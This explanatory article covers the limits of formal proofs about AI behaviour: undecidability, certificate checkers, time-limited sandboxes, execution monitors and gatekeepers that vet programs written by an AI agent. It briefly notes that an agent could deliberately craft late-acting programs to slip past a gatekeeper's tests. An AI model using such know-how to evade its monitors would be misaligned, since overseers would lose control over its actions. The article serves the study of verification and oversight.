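# When formal proofs about the unbounded behaviour of AI systems can be trusted

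## What a proof about all future behaviour claims

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a computer system behaves. Testers run a system only on chosen inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input and every length of run. Engineers already verify ordinary software this way, and Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, give an operating-system kernel and a compiler as examples. Some researchers now want similar proofs for AI systems, such as a proof that an agent never gets out of its isolated environment or that a controller never steers two aircraft into each other.

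Statements of this kind concern a system's *unbounded behaviour*, which is everything it does on every input over any number of steps. The ideas needed to understand them come from logic and programming theory, and most date from the 1930s to the 1980s.

### States, steps and runs

A simple example is a water tank that starts at level 5 and has a controller with one rule, which is to add 2 if the level is at most 6 and otherwise drain 3. The *state* of this system is the level, a *step* is one use of the rule, and a *run* is the resulting sequence of states, here 5, 7, 4, 6, 8, 5, 7 and so on. The same terms apply to programs and robots, but a program's state includes the contents of its memory and its place in the code, and a robot's state also has to include some mathematical description of its surroundings.

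Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property when all its runs are in the set. Repeating the last state forever turns a run that stops into an infinite sequence.

A test covers only the beginning of one run. For the tank, one short test is enough, because nothing outside disturbs the water and the level returns to 5 after five steps, so everything later is repetition. But if the tank may start at any level from 0 to 8, fractions included, there are infinitely many runs, and no list of tests covers them all. The same is true of a program that accepts arbitrary input. Passing a test proves that the program did nothing wrong on one input for a certain number of steps, but even a million passed tests leave open whether some other input would make it go wrong.

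### "Never" and "always eventually"

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might want to prove into *safety properties*, claims that something will not happen, and *liveness properties*, claims that something must happen. These generalise two notions that Robert Floyd had treated in 1967 for single-process programs: that the program never stops with a wrong answer, and that it does stop. Lamport later explained in a retrospective that he needed something wider because few multiprocess programs were supposed to stop. Controllers and long-running agents are rarely supposed to stop either.

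Alpern and Schneider made the division exact. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$. A property $P$ is a safety property when every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that is already beyond repair:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta \;\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\beta$ ranges over all infinite continuations. Once the forbidden event has happened, no later good conduct undoes it, and one can point to the moment. For a liveness property the condition runs the other way: every finite beginning, however bad it looks, has some continuation that puts the whole run in $P$. One of their examples is guaranteed service, the claim that every request eventually gets an answer. This is a *response property*, and no finite run can refute it, because the answer may still come.

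Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "answers every request within ten steps" is a safety property because ten steps without an answer refute it. Many requirements combine the two types, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction matters in practice because the two types are proved differently. To prove safety, one finds a condition that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing until the awaited event occurs and that cannot decrease forever.

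### Three forms of statement

The *arithmetical hierarchy* classifies statements about numbers by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in front of a decidable check, which is one that a program can always finish with a yes or a no. It also applies to statements about programs, because a number can encode a program, an input or a run.

Let $\mathrm{Opens}(p,x,s)$ mean that program $p$, started on input $x$, has opened a certain file within $s$ steps. Anyone can settle this by running $p$ for $s$ steps; the step limit is what makes the check decidable. Likewise let $\mathrm{Answers}(p,n,t)$ mean that $p$ has answered request number $n$ within $t$ steps. Then:

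- "This program opens the file" is $\exists x\,\exists s\;\mathrm{Opens}(p,x,s)$. It is a Sigma-1 statement, of the form "there is a $w$ that passes a check".
- "It never opens the file" is $\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Opens}(p,x,s)$. It is a Pi-1 statement, "every $w$ passes a check".
- "It answers every request" is $\forall n\,\exists t\;\mathrm{Answers}(p,n,t)$. It is a Pi-2 statement, "for every $n$ there is a $w$ that passes a check".

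Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one block, since a single number can encode a pair of numbers. The number in the name is the number of blocks, and the Greek letter shows which kind of quantifier comes first.

These forms differ in what observation can establish. If the program does open the file, one input and one step count are enough to prove it. If it never does, no observation can establish that, though a single run that opens the file would refute the claim. Observation can neither establish nor refute the response claim, because the next request may go unanswered after a thousand answered ones, and a request that has waited a thousand steps may get its answer at the next. Pérez-Acle (2026) reports in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no rephrasing can, in general, bring the response claim down to the level of the safety claim.

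### Certificates and checkers

A finite proof can establish a Pi-1 statement, which covers infinitely many cases, because it serves as a *certificate*, a finite object that a program can check in finite time to establish a claim. The program that accepts or rejects it is the *checker*. In Pérez-Acle's definition, the checker must stop on every candidate, but the search for one that it accepts may go on forever.

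The certificate for "this program opens the file" is an input and a number of steps, and the checker runs the program on that input for that many steps. A formal proof can serve as the certificate for "it never opens the file". Lamport described a formal proof as one written in a precise enough system, and in enough detail, for a computer to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, such a system, or *theory*, consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a program can always decide whether a given finite sequence of formulas is a proof in it.

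The statement "this theory proves that the program never opens the file" is Sigma-1, with the proof as its witness, although the statement proved is Pi-1. Kang and Kim build their paper on substituting the Sigma-1 statement for the Pi-1 one. This substitution makes verification possible, but it also requires grounds for inferring "this is true" from "the checker accepted this".

Such grounds are called *soundness*, a term people apply to methods, checkers and theories. A sound method never accepts a system that violates the property. A sound checker never accepts an invalid certificate. A sound theory proves only true statements, though for some purposes a weaker condition is enough, such as that every Pi-1 statement it proves is true. In practice, one kind of soundness can be present without another. Kang and Kim point out that a faultless checker may implement a theory that proves a falsehood,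 and that a checker with a programming error may implement a sound theory.

*Completeness*, the converse of soundness, requires that the method accept every system that has the property, or that every such system have a certificate. It is difficult to meet both requirements but trivial to meet either alone, because a method that rejects everything is sound and a method that accepts everything is complete.

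### Why no procedure sorts all programs

Nobody can have both for programs in general because of the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Textbooks usually credit the problem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Lucas (2021) recounts in *The origins of the halting problem* that its name and apparently its first statement came later.

Suppose some program $D$ solved the halting problem, so that for any program $e$ and input $n$, $D$ always stops and correctly outputs whether $e$ halts on $n$. Now write a program $G$ that takes a number $n$, treats it as the code of a program, and runs $D$ to check whether that program halts on its own code. $G$ loops forever if $D$ outputs yes, and halts if $D$ outputs no. Now run $G$ on its own code, $g$. If $D$ outputs that $G$ halts on $g$, then $G$ loops, and if $D$ outputs that $G$ does not halt, then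 $G$ halts. $D$ is wrong in both cases, so no such $D$ exists.

If a program halts, running it will eventually show this, but there is no general way to confirm that a program never halts. Suppose that a sound checker had a certificate for every non-halting program. Then we could alternate between running a program for one step and searching for its certificate for one step. One of the two would eventually succeed, which would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Hence no sound checker for "never halts" is complete.

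The same result holds for whether a program ever opens the file. Given a program $e$ and an input $w$, we can write a new program that simulates $e$ on $w$ without touching the file, then opens the file if the simulation halts. The new program opens the file exactly when $e$ halts on $w$, so a procedure that could decide whether any given program ever opens the file would solve the halting problem. Turing's own theorem was closer to this version than to the textbook one because, as Kang and Kim note, he asked whether a machine will ever print a given symbol.

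Turing's argument rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but it leaves open a proof that one particular program is safe. Kang and Kim say that taking it to exclude such proofs misreads undecidability. For any one program, a correct procedure trivially exists, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is right about it, and a proof is one way to find out which. Engineers can also choose which program to build, which the theorem does not take into account. Kang and Kim conclude that one should construct a system so that its safety has a proof before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof afterwards.

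Individual programs can still be very hard to verify. Pérez-Acle gives a short program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled since the eighteenth century. No counterexample is known below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program will pass any practical test. A certificate of safety for it would prove the conjecture.

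Real computers have finite memories, so strictly they fall outside Turing's theorem. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, and one could in principle check every state that it can reach. Kang and Kim accept this but answer that nobody can carry out the check in practice. Even a thousand bits allow about $10^{301}$ states. Anyone defending a real system therefore still needs an argument that does not go through the states one at a time.

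### What a theory cannot prove

The halting problem also limits what can be proved. Suppose a theory proved every true statement of the form "program $p$ never opens the file", and no false ones. Then we could find out whether any program $p$ ever opens the file by alternating between running $p$ and going through the theory's proofs in order of length. Eventually, either $p$ would open the file or we would find a proof that it never does. But no procedure can sort all programs in this way. So for any theory that proves no false statements of this form, there is a program that never opens the file even though the theory does not prove this.

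This is one form of the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In the general form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013), any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statement of its own language neither proved nor disproved. Logicians call a theory *consistent* when it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *complete* when it proves or disproves every statement in its language. This sense of *complete* differs from the one used for certificates. Raatikainen's *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* credits Rosser with the 1936 improvement that lets the theorem require only consistency. A stronger theory may well settle the missing statement, but it will leave other statements undecided.

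Gödel's second theorem is that such a system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. This matters for safety proofs because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including "this program never opens the file" for a program that opens it at once. A safety proof can therefore be trusted only if its theory is consistent, and for "never" claims, at least, no other assumption about the theory is needed. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, describe it as the consensus view that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, although ZFC cannot prove this.

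### An invariant for the tank

None of these limits prevents a proof about the tank. Suppose the tank runs dry if its level falls below 0 and spills if it rises above 8. The claim that neither ever happens is a safety claim about unlimited time, and its proof takes two lines of arithmetic.

The proof uses an *inductive invariant*, a set of states with three features. It contains every starting state, no single step leads out of it, and it contains no bad state. Take all levels from 0 to 8. The starting level, 5, is among them, and by choice no bad level is. That leaves the steps:

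- From a level between 0 and 6 the controller adds 2, and the new level lies between 2 and 8.
- From a level above 6 and up to 8 the controller drains 3, and the new level lies above 3 and is at most 5.

Either way, the level is still between 0 and 8. It starts in that range, and if it is in the range after $k$ steps, it is also in the range after $k+1$, so it is in the range after any number of steps. The proof doesn't require following any run. The same argument covers a tank that starts at any level from 0 to 8, including fractions, and no list of tests could cover all of those levels.

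The weaker claim that the level is never exactly 9 is true, since the tank that starts at 5 only visits 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. But the set "every level except 9" fails the check for an invariant. It contains the start and excludes the bad state, but one step can lead out of it. At level 12, which is in the set, the controller drains 3 because the level is above 6, and the result is 9.

The tank never gets to 12, but the one-step check covers every state in the proposed set, reachable or not. Its failure at 12 is therefore not a counterexample to the claim. The set is too large, and the remedy is to *strengthen* it, which means proving a more restrictive statement that implies the original one. Removing 12 alone does not help, because 15 leads to 12, 18 leads to 15, and so on without end. The set from 0 to 8 excludes all of these states and passes the check. Finding the right stronger statement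 usually takes most of the effort.

A suitable set exists for any safe system, because the set of all states the system can reach meets all three conditions. For the tank that starts at 5, this set is {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}. But a checker can verify this only if the set has a finite description and there is a proof that it meets the conditions. Because of the halting problem, some safe programs have no such description and proof in a given theory.

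Lamport's example from 1977 has the same form as the claim about level 9. One process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most $b$, another takes them out, and their steps may interleave in any order. If $n$ is the number of messages in the buffer, the claim is that $0 \le n \le b$ at all times. The producer compares two counters, $s$ for messages sent and $r$ for messages received, to see whether there is room, then inserts a message, then raises $s$. The claim alone fails the one-step check, because if the buffer is full and the producer has already passed its comparison, the producer's next step inserts one message too many. No actual run reaches that state, but $0 \le n \le b$ does not exclude it.

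Lamport fixed this by attaching to each point in each process a stronger condition that relates $n$ to the difference between the counters. He showed that no step of either process makes any of these conditions false, and the bound on $n$ followed. He did not assume that the program has finitely many states, so the method works for variables that can take infinitely many values.

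## A gatekeeper for programs written by an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent writes small programs to carry out its tasks, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper lacks the advantage of someone who designs a tank controller or a message buffer, who knows the system and can look for an invariant that fits it. Pérez-Acle studies how much such a gatekeeper can achieve if it must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly, can read the code and may take as long as it likes, so any failure comes from the limits of computation.

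### Three rules and two rulebooks

The programs are in a language that can express any computation, and nothing limits their time or memory. An observer can see a program perform a forbidden action, publish a value or return an answer. The observer sees no internal steps and no clock, and so cannot tell a program that has stopped without answering from one that is still working. Pérez-Acle considers three rules, each on its own:

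- *Safety*: run on input 0, the program never performs the forbidden action.
- *Confidentiality*: given a secret bit, the program publishes the same sequence of values whether the bit is 0 or 1.
- *Response*: on every input, the program eventually returns a valid answer.

A *rulebook* here is a finite rule with a checker, and it covers a program if the checker accepts some certificate for that program. A permissive rulebook covers programs that may run, and a prohibitive rulebook covers programs that may not. Both can be sound and complete only if it is decidable whether a program may run, because a search that alternated between the two kinds of certificate would then settle the question for every program.

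None of these three rules is decidable, but they do not all fail in the same way:

| Rule | Sound and complete rulebook of violators? | Sound and complete rulebook of compliant programs? | Level of "this program complies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No | Pi-1 |
| Confidentiality | No | No | Pi-2 |
| Response | No | No | Pi-2 |

The one "yes" holds because the number of steps before the violation serves as a certificate, as it does for the program that opens a file.

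### Halting questions in disguise

The argument for safety is the same as the one already given for the file. A program that simulates a machine and misbehaves if the simulation halts is safe exactly when the machine never halts. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), where the misbehaviour is a routine named HarmHumans that does harm and finishes in finite time. The simulation itself harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so the program does harm exactly when the simulated machine halts. A procedure that could predict harm for every program and input would therefore solve the halting problem.

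Alfonseca and colleagues also concluded that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than the best human minds. This conclusion further assumes that such a machine must be able to simulate every Turing machine on every input. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) disputed it in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that engineers reason about particular programs and could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The objection has less force against a gatekeeper that is required to judge whatever the agent sends, because it does face arbitrary programs. But the objection also suggests a solution, which is to stop requiring the gatekeeper to judge every program.

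For confidentiality, Pérez-Acle needs two constructions, one to show that no sound checker can certify every compliant program and one to show the same for leaking programs. The first program simulates a machine and publishes the secret bit if the simulation halts. It keeps the secret exactly when the machine never halts, so certifying compliance would certify non-halting, which no sound checker can do for every non-halting machine. The second program publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it simulates the machine and publishes 0 only if the simulation halts. This program leaks exactly when the machine never halts, because it then publishes 0 if the secret is 0 and nothing if the secret is 1. Certifying the leak would therefore also certify non-halting.

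A similar pair of programs works for response. The first simulates a machine and answers if the simulation halts, so it breaks the rule exactly when the machine never halts. The second, on input $n$, simulates the machine for $n$ steps, then loops forever if the machine has halted by then and answers otherwise, so it obeys the rule exactly when the machine never halts.

Pérez-Acle also proves that safety is *Pi-1-complete* and that confidentiality and response are *Pi-2-complete*. In this third sense of *complete*, a problem is complete for a level if it belongs to that level and a program can translate every problem in the level into it, so no reformulation can move it lower. Response is already stated in Pi-2 form. Confidentiality has that form because, for every value that one run publishes, there must be a time by which the other run has published the same value at the same position.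 This depends on the observer having no clock. If the observer had one, the rule would require the two runs to match at every step, which is only a Pi-1 condition.

Because of this difference in level, a hypothetical device that answered every halting question correctly would decide safety, but Pérez-Acle proves that it would not decide confidentiality or response.

### What a finite record can settle

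One theorem explains all of these failures. A *finite record* is a list of finitely many visible events on finitely many inputs, such as "on input 0, published 7, then performed the forbidden action". The theorem applies to any rule that sorts programs into two sides by their visible behaviour alone. Pérez-Acle proves that the programs on a given side have a sound and complete rulebook exactly when some procedure can list a set of finite records such that a program is on that side if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them.

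This imposes two conditions. First, a program whose behaviour has put it on that side must stay there whatever it does later. Second, finitely many events must be enough to put it there. "Performs the forbidden action" meets both conditions. "Never performs it" fails the first, because the next event may be the forbidden one. "Leaks the secret" also fails the first, because a run that has published less than the other may catch up. "Answers every input" fails the second, because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs.

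A quick way to test any such rule is to check which side of it contains the silent program, which runs forever and never does anything visible. If the rule permits some programs and forbids others, that side has no complete rulebook. Every other program does everything the silent one does and possibly more, so a finite record that admitted the silent program would admit all programs.

Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules for agents to require a visible act where possible. For example, evidence can confirm that a program "calls the audit hook on input 0" or "publishes a signed attestation before acting". These requirements do not replace prohibitions, because a program that has called the audit hook may still perform the forbidden action afterwards.

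One example is the program that performs the forbidden action only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the prohibitive rulebook has a certificate for this program. If the conjecture is true, no record of the program running without performing the action can prove that it never will, and the theory that the gatekeeper relies on may not contain a proof either.

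Pérez-Acle ran this program under time limits from 10 steps to a million. It passed every test, and in the longest one it checked every even number up to 2,000,004. As a control, Pérez-Acle wrote a similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001. The test can therefore detect a violation, but only one that occurs within its time limit.

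Pérez-Acle says that the Collatz conjecture would serve just as well, but this is doubtful. The conjecture is that a certain arithmetical rule leads from every starting number to 1, so as stated it has the same Pi-2 form as response. A program could detect a starting number that leads into another loop, but not one whose sequence grows forever.

### A safe program that every sound rulebook misses

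The results so far show that a sound permissive rulebook leaves out some safe program, and Pérez-Acle also shows how to write one down. Let $V$ be the rulebook's checker. Build a program $q$ that does the following:

1. It obtains a copy of its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programming languages, guarantees that such a program exists.
2. It goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which encodes a possible certificate, and runs $V$ to see whether that certificate establishes that $q$ is safe.
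3. If $V$ accepts one, $q$ performs the forbidden action.

Suppose the rulebook had a certificate for $q$. Then $q$ would eventually find it and perform the forbidden action, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for $q$. The search then never succeeds and $q$ never does anything forbidden, so $q$ is a safe program that the rulebook does not cover.

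The program $q$ contains the checker's code plus code for the search and the self-reference, whose length does not depend on the rulebook. So if the checker is $n$ bits long, $q$ is $n + O(1)$ bits long. Adding $q$ to the rulebook as a special case does not make the rulebook complete, because the enlarged checker omits another safe program. Every sound permissive rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs. If it omitted only finitely many, adding them all would give a complete rulebook, which cannot exist.

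Pérez-Acle built $q$ for four simple sound checkers, one of which accepts a program only if its text does not contain the forbidden operation. None of the checkers certified its own $q$, and none of these programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long and the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters, so each $q$ was between three and sixteen times as long as its checker. "About $n$ bits" is therefore accurate only for large rulebooks.

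We can see that $q$ is safe, although the rulebook cannot certify it, because our argument assumes that the rulebook is sound. Suppose the certificates are proofs in some theory. If the theory could prove that it never certifies an unsafe program, it could also prove, by the same argument, that $q$ is safe. Then $q$ would find that proof and act, and the theory would have proved a falsehood. So a sound theory cannot prove its own soundness even for safety claims, which is close to Gödel's second theorem. Someone who trusts the theory can add its soundness as a new axiom and certify $q$, but the stronger theory will also fail to certify some safe program.

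### What a time limit changes

Systems that run submitted code usually limit how long it may run. Ethereum, for example, limits the computation in every transaction. With a limit of $T$ steps, the safety rule becomes "does not perform the forbidden action within $T$ steps", which is decidable because the gatekeeper can run the program for $T$ steps and watch. Confidentiality and response become decidable in the same way, provided the response rule covers only a fixed number of inputs.

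One might hope that a clever gatekeeper could read the code and reach a verdict sooner. Pérez-Acle shows that this is impossible if the gatekeeper must always be right. Let $D$ be any checker that always stops and is meant to decide the rule for every program and every limit. Build a program $d_T$ that runs $D$ on $d_T$'s own code with limit $T$, and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If $D$ outputs "permitted", $d_T$ performs the forbidden action, and if $D$ outputs "forbidden", $d_T$ stops without doing anything. If $D$ reaches its verdict early enough for $d_T$ to react within $T$ steps, the verdict is wrong either way. An always-correct $D$ must therefore be slow on this program. When simulating another program costs only a constant factor, the bound is

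$$c\,(t + \ell) \ge T - c_0,$$

where $t$ is the time that $D$ takes on $d_T$, $\ell$ is the length of the input to $D$, which grows only like $\log T$, and $c$ and $c_0$ are constants. The factor $c$ depends on the checker, so "about the whole limit" means at least a fixed fraction of it.

The code of $d_T$ is also short, because $T$ appears in it only as a number, and writing a limit of a million takes just 20 bits. So the checker's running time can be exponential in the length of its input. A sandbox can instead run the program for $T$ steps and block the forbidden action if it comes up. Any check of the code that is faster than this by more than a constant factor in the worst case must abstain or make mistakes on some programs.

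Pérez-Acle also had eight gatekeepers each judge the program written against it, with limits that doubled from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for all $T$ steps of the limit was right all eight times and took $T+1$ steps. The other seven were wrong every time. They included one that looked for the forbidden operation in the code, one that judged programs by their length, and one that flipped a coin. Another simulated the program for half the limit and reached its verdict after $T/2 + 1$ steps. The program then performed the forbidden action at step $T/2 + 3$, still within the limit.

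### Machines with finitely many states

One objection is that a real computer has finite memory. Kang and Kim reply that nobody can check all of its states in practice. The time-limit theorem makes this reply more precise. A program with $m$ bits of state, counting both its memory and its place in the code, has at most $2^m$ states. The program is deterministic, so if it has not performed the forbidden action within $2^m$ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop forever. For such programs, "never" therefore means the same as "not within $2^m$ steps". Applying the theorem with $T = 2^m$ shows that any checker that always correctly decides whether a program performs the action within $2^m$ steps needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some program whose code is only on the order of $m$ bits long.

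The program that forces the checker to take so long has short code, but it runs the whole checker inside itself, which may take far more than $m$ bits of memory. The bound therefore does not rule out a checker that is fast on all programs that fit into $m$ bits of memory.

For those programs Pérez-Acle proves a bound on memory instead. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of its verdict. This takes as much memory as the checker, plus an amount that depends on the length of the checker's code. If the total were $m$ bits or less, the checker would have to judge this program and would be wrong about it. So, apart from that extra amount, an always-correct checker needs at least as much memory as the programs it judges, which means that a small trusted gatekeeper cannot be right about every program that a large machine can run.

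### How often random programs cause trouble

All these programs are built to defeat the gatekeeper. For comparison with ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones for a simple machine with three registers, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Each went through tests of 4 to 4,096 steps. Pérez-Acle labelled a program safe or unsafe only on conclusive grounds, for example because it had halted, had returned to an earlier configuration or contained no instruction for the forbidden action. The error counts exclude programs that could not be labelled this way.

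Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those acted almost at once. At every length, the median unsafe program performed the forbidden action between its second and its sixth step. The misses were as follows:

| Length of test | Unsafe programs that the test wrongly permitted |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | none at length 4, rising to 30.2% at length 24 |
| 16 steps | up to 2.9% at length 24 |
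| 32 steps | up to 0.2% at length 24 |
| 64 steps | two programs |
| 128 steps or more | none |

A fairly short test is almost always right for these programs, but longer programs need longer tests. No test is long enough for all programs, because a program can count down from a large number before it acts.

For confidentiality, by contrast, tests of 128 steps or more no longer permitted any program that leaked, but they still forbade some that did not, and longer tests did not reduce the number. Depending on program length, between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs failed every test of 64 steps or more. The 4,096-step test forbade 5,434 compliant programs, and every one published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds. Wherever the test stops, one run is ahead of the other, so the two outputs look different. A longer test cannot remove this problem,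 which comes from the "there is a time" part of the confidentiality rule.

Pérez-Acle notes that these rates hold for programs drawn uniformly at random and do not estimate how deployed agents behave. An agent does not pick instructions at random, and one trying to get past the gatekeeper could write the rare sort of program on purpose. The true miss rates may also be somewhat higher because of the exclusions, since a program that acts very late is harder to settle.

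### Lists that admit enough

A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program in order to be useful. Let $P$ be the set of programs that it may admit, and let $O$ be the set of those that it must admit, for instance because the agent cannot do its job without them. The gatekeeper then needs a set $A$ of programs to let in that satisfies

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

Pérez-Acle calls such a set a *separator*. If the gatekeeper must always reach a verdict, it needs a decidable separator. If it may keep some programs waiting forever, a set for which it has certificates is enough. In either case, $P$ itself need not be decidable.

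For example, let $O$ consist of all programs with exactly two instructions, where the first loads a number and the second returns it. These programs obey all three rules and are recognisable from their text. The gatekeeper can admit them and refuse everything else, and it never makes a mistake even though none of the three rules is decidable. But if $O$ includes every safe program, no separator exists, because $A$ would have to equal $P$.

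Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider proved in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that a check before execution can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, the check has to enforce a stricter one. For example, a gatekeeper meant to admit only programs that eventually stop can admit those that stop within 100 steps and refuse all others, including those that would stop later.

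The verifier for eBPF, a system for loading small extension programs into the Linux kernel, admits only the extensions that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. An author whose safe program it rejects can rewrite the program in a form that the verifier accepts.

*Proof-carrying code* moves the search for a proof from the gatekeeper to the supplier, who must send each program with a proof that it is safe. The search may never end, but the gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which always takes a finite time. Only programs that have such a proof can be admitted this way, so infinitely many safe programs, including $q$, are still kept out.

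A cruder list rejects more safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on systems with so few states that a program can classify them all exactly. The list "the forbidden action appears nowhere" covered 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, the coverage of the list "publishes nothing" fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. A more refined analysis would cover more.

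The gatekeeper can also control programs as they run instead of judging them in advance. Hamlen and colleagues study *execution monitors*, which watch a running program and step in when it is about to break the policy. A monitor can enforce "never performs the forbidden action" by blocking that action, without anyone having to determine whether the program would perform it if unmonitored. Hamlen and colleagues show that the policies a monitor can enforce all lie in Pi-1, so a monitor can stop a program but cannot enforce response, which would require making the program answer.

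Rewriting programs before they run can enforce some policies that monitors can't. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory that contains a secret file and a policy that untrusted programs must behave exactly as if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this policy, because it lies outside Pi-1. But a rewriter can change each program so that every directory listing it requests omits the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. The rewriter doesn't need to find out which programs would have broken the policy, because it hides the file from all of them.

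### Why a better search leaves the limit in place

Kang and Kim prove that the gatekeeper's limit remains even if a powerful AI system helps it find evidence that simpler searches miss. They model the AI system as a *proposer*, which can be any program that always stops and that, given a problem $a$ and a number $k$, outputs its $k$-th candidate answer to $a$. A checker tests the candidates one by one. A stopping rule, which can also be any program that always stops, sets how many candidates to try for each problem. The procedure outputs "yes" as soon as a candidate passes and "no" if they all fail.

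Every "yes" is correct, because the checker has accepted an actual answer. But if no procedure can decide which problems have an answer, the search wrongly outputs "no" on infinitely many problems that do have one. For example, suppose each problem is a program, and an answer is an input and a number of steps that lead to a violation. If the search wrongly output "no" on only finitely many unsafe programs, a table could list them all. The search and the table together would then sort all programs into safe and unsafe, which is impossible. The proof requires only that the proposer is a program that always stops, so it applies equally to a search that tries candidates in numerical order and to a model trained on every exploit ever written.

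The trouble would remain without the stopping rule. A search that has no limit and eventually tries every candidate will find an answer if there is one, but will run forever if there is none. While the search is running, the gatekeeper cannot determine which case it is in.

A better proposer finds more answers within a given budget, which can be very useful. How much harm the remaining errors do depends on what the gatekeeper searches for. If it looks for violations and runs every program in which it finds none, it will admit infinitely many unsafe programs. If it looks for proofs of safety and runs only programs for which it finds one, it will admit no unsafe program as long as its rulebook is sound, and its only errors will be refusals of safe programs. A better AI system can reduce these refusals, but it cannot find a proof of safety for a program like $q$, because the rulebook contains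 none.

Kang and Kim's proposer always produces the same candidates for the same problem, whereas language models usually sample their outputs at random. Pérez-Acle's results cover that case. A gatekeeper that may flip coins but must never admit a forbidden program can guarantee no more than a deterministic gatekeeper that may keep programs waiting. Tolerating errors doesn't help either. Suppose a randomised classifier gave the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every program. One could simulate it on longer and longer sequences of coin flips, adding up the probability of each verdict until one total passed one half. This would be a deterministic procedure that sorts all programs correctly. No such procedure exists for any of the three rules, so the randomised classifier can't exist either.

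## The claim that no general AI system can be certified aligned

The limits on a gatekeeper also apply when the program it judges is the AI system itself. Several authors have concluded that nobody can certify an AI system as *aligned*, meaning roughly that it does what its designers intend. Their arguments use a generalisation of the halting problem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

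A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. "Outputs a prime number on every input" is such a property. "Has fewer than a hundred lines" is not semantic, and an algorithm can decide it by counting lines.

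The proof generalises the construction for the program that opens a file. Suppose the silent program lacks the property, and let $g$ be a program that has it. For any machine $M$ and input $w$, we can build a program that first simulates $M$ on $w$ and, if the simulation ends, runs $g$ on the new program's own input. If $M$ halts on $w$, the new program computes the same thing as $g$ and has the property. Otherwise, the new program is silent and lacks the property. Deciding the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, the same construction works with a $g$ that lacks it and the answers swapped.

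Rice's theorem applies to alignment because whether a system is aligned depends on its behaviour, and some systems are aligned while others are not. So no algorithm can sort all AI systems into aligned and misaligned ones.

### A judge, and machines that must halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) define alignment using a *judge*, a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns true or false. They assume that the judge already encodes human intentions, and ask whether a given system satisfies it on every input. To show that no verifier can answer this correctly for every system, they describe a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then behaves in a way that makes the verdict wrong.

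The claim has two readings, depending on how alignment is defined. Under the first definition, every output the system produces passes the judge, which is a Pi-1 statement in the arithmetical hierarchy. Under the second, the system eventually produces a passing output on every input, which is a Pi-2 statement, like the response rule. Both versions are undecidable, but the formal proof that Melo and colleagues give works only for the second, because it requires a program that produces no output to count as misaligned. Such a program is aligned under the first definition, so the construction has to be reversed for the proof to work there.

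Like Kang and Kim, Melo and colleagues conclude that one should design systems to be provable. They propose building systems from parts and operations that have been proven to preserve the desired property. Their first example is a feedforward neural network, which always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations. If its input has $L$ bits, one could in principle run the judge on all $2^L$ possible inputs.

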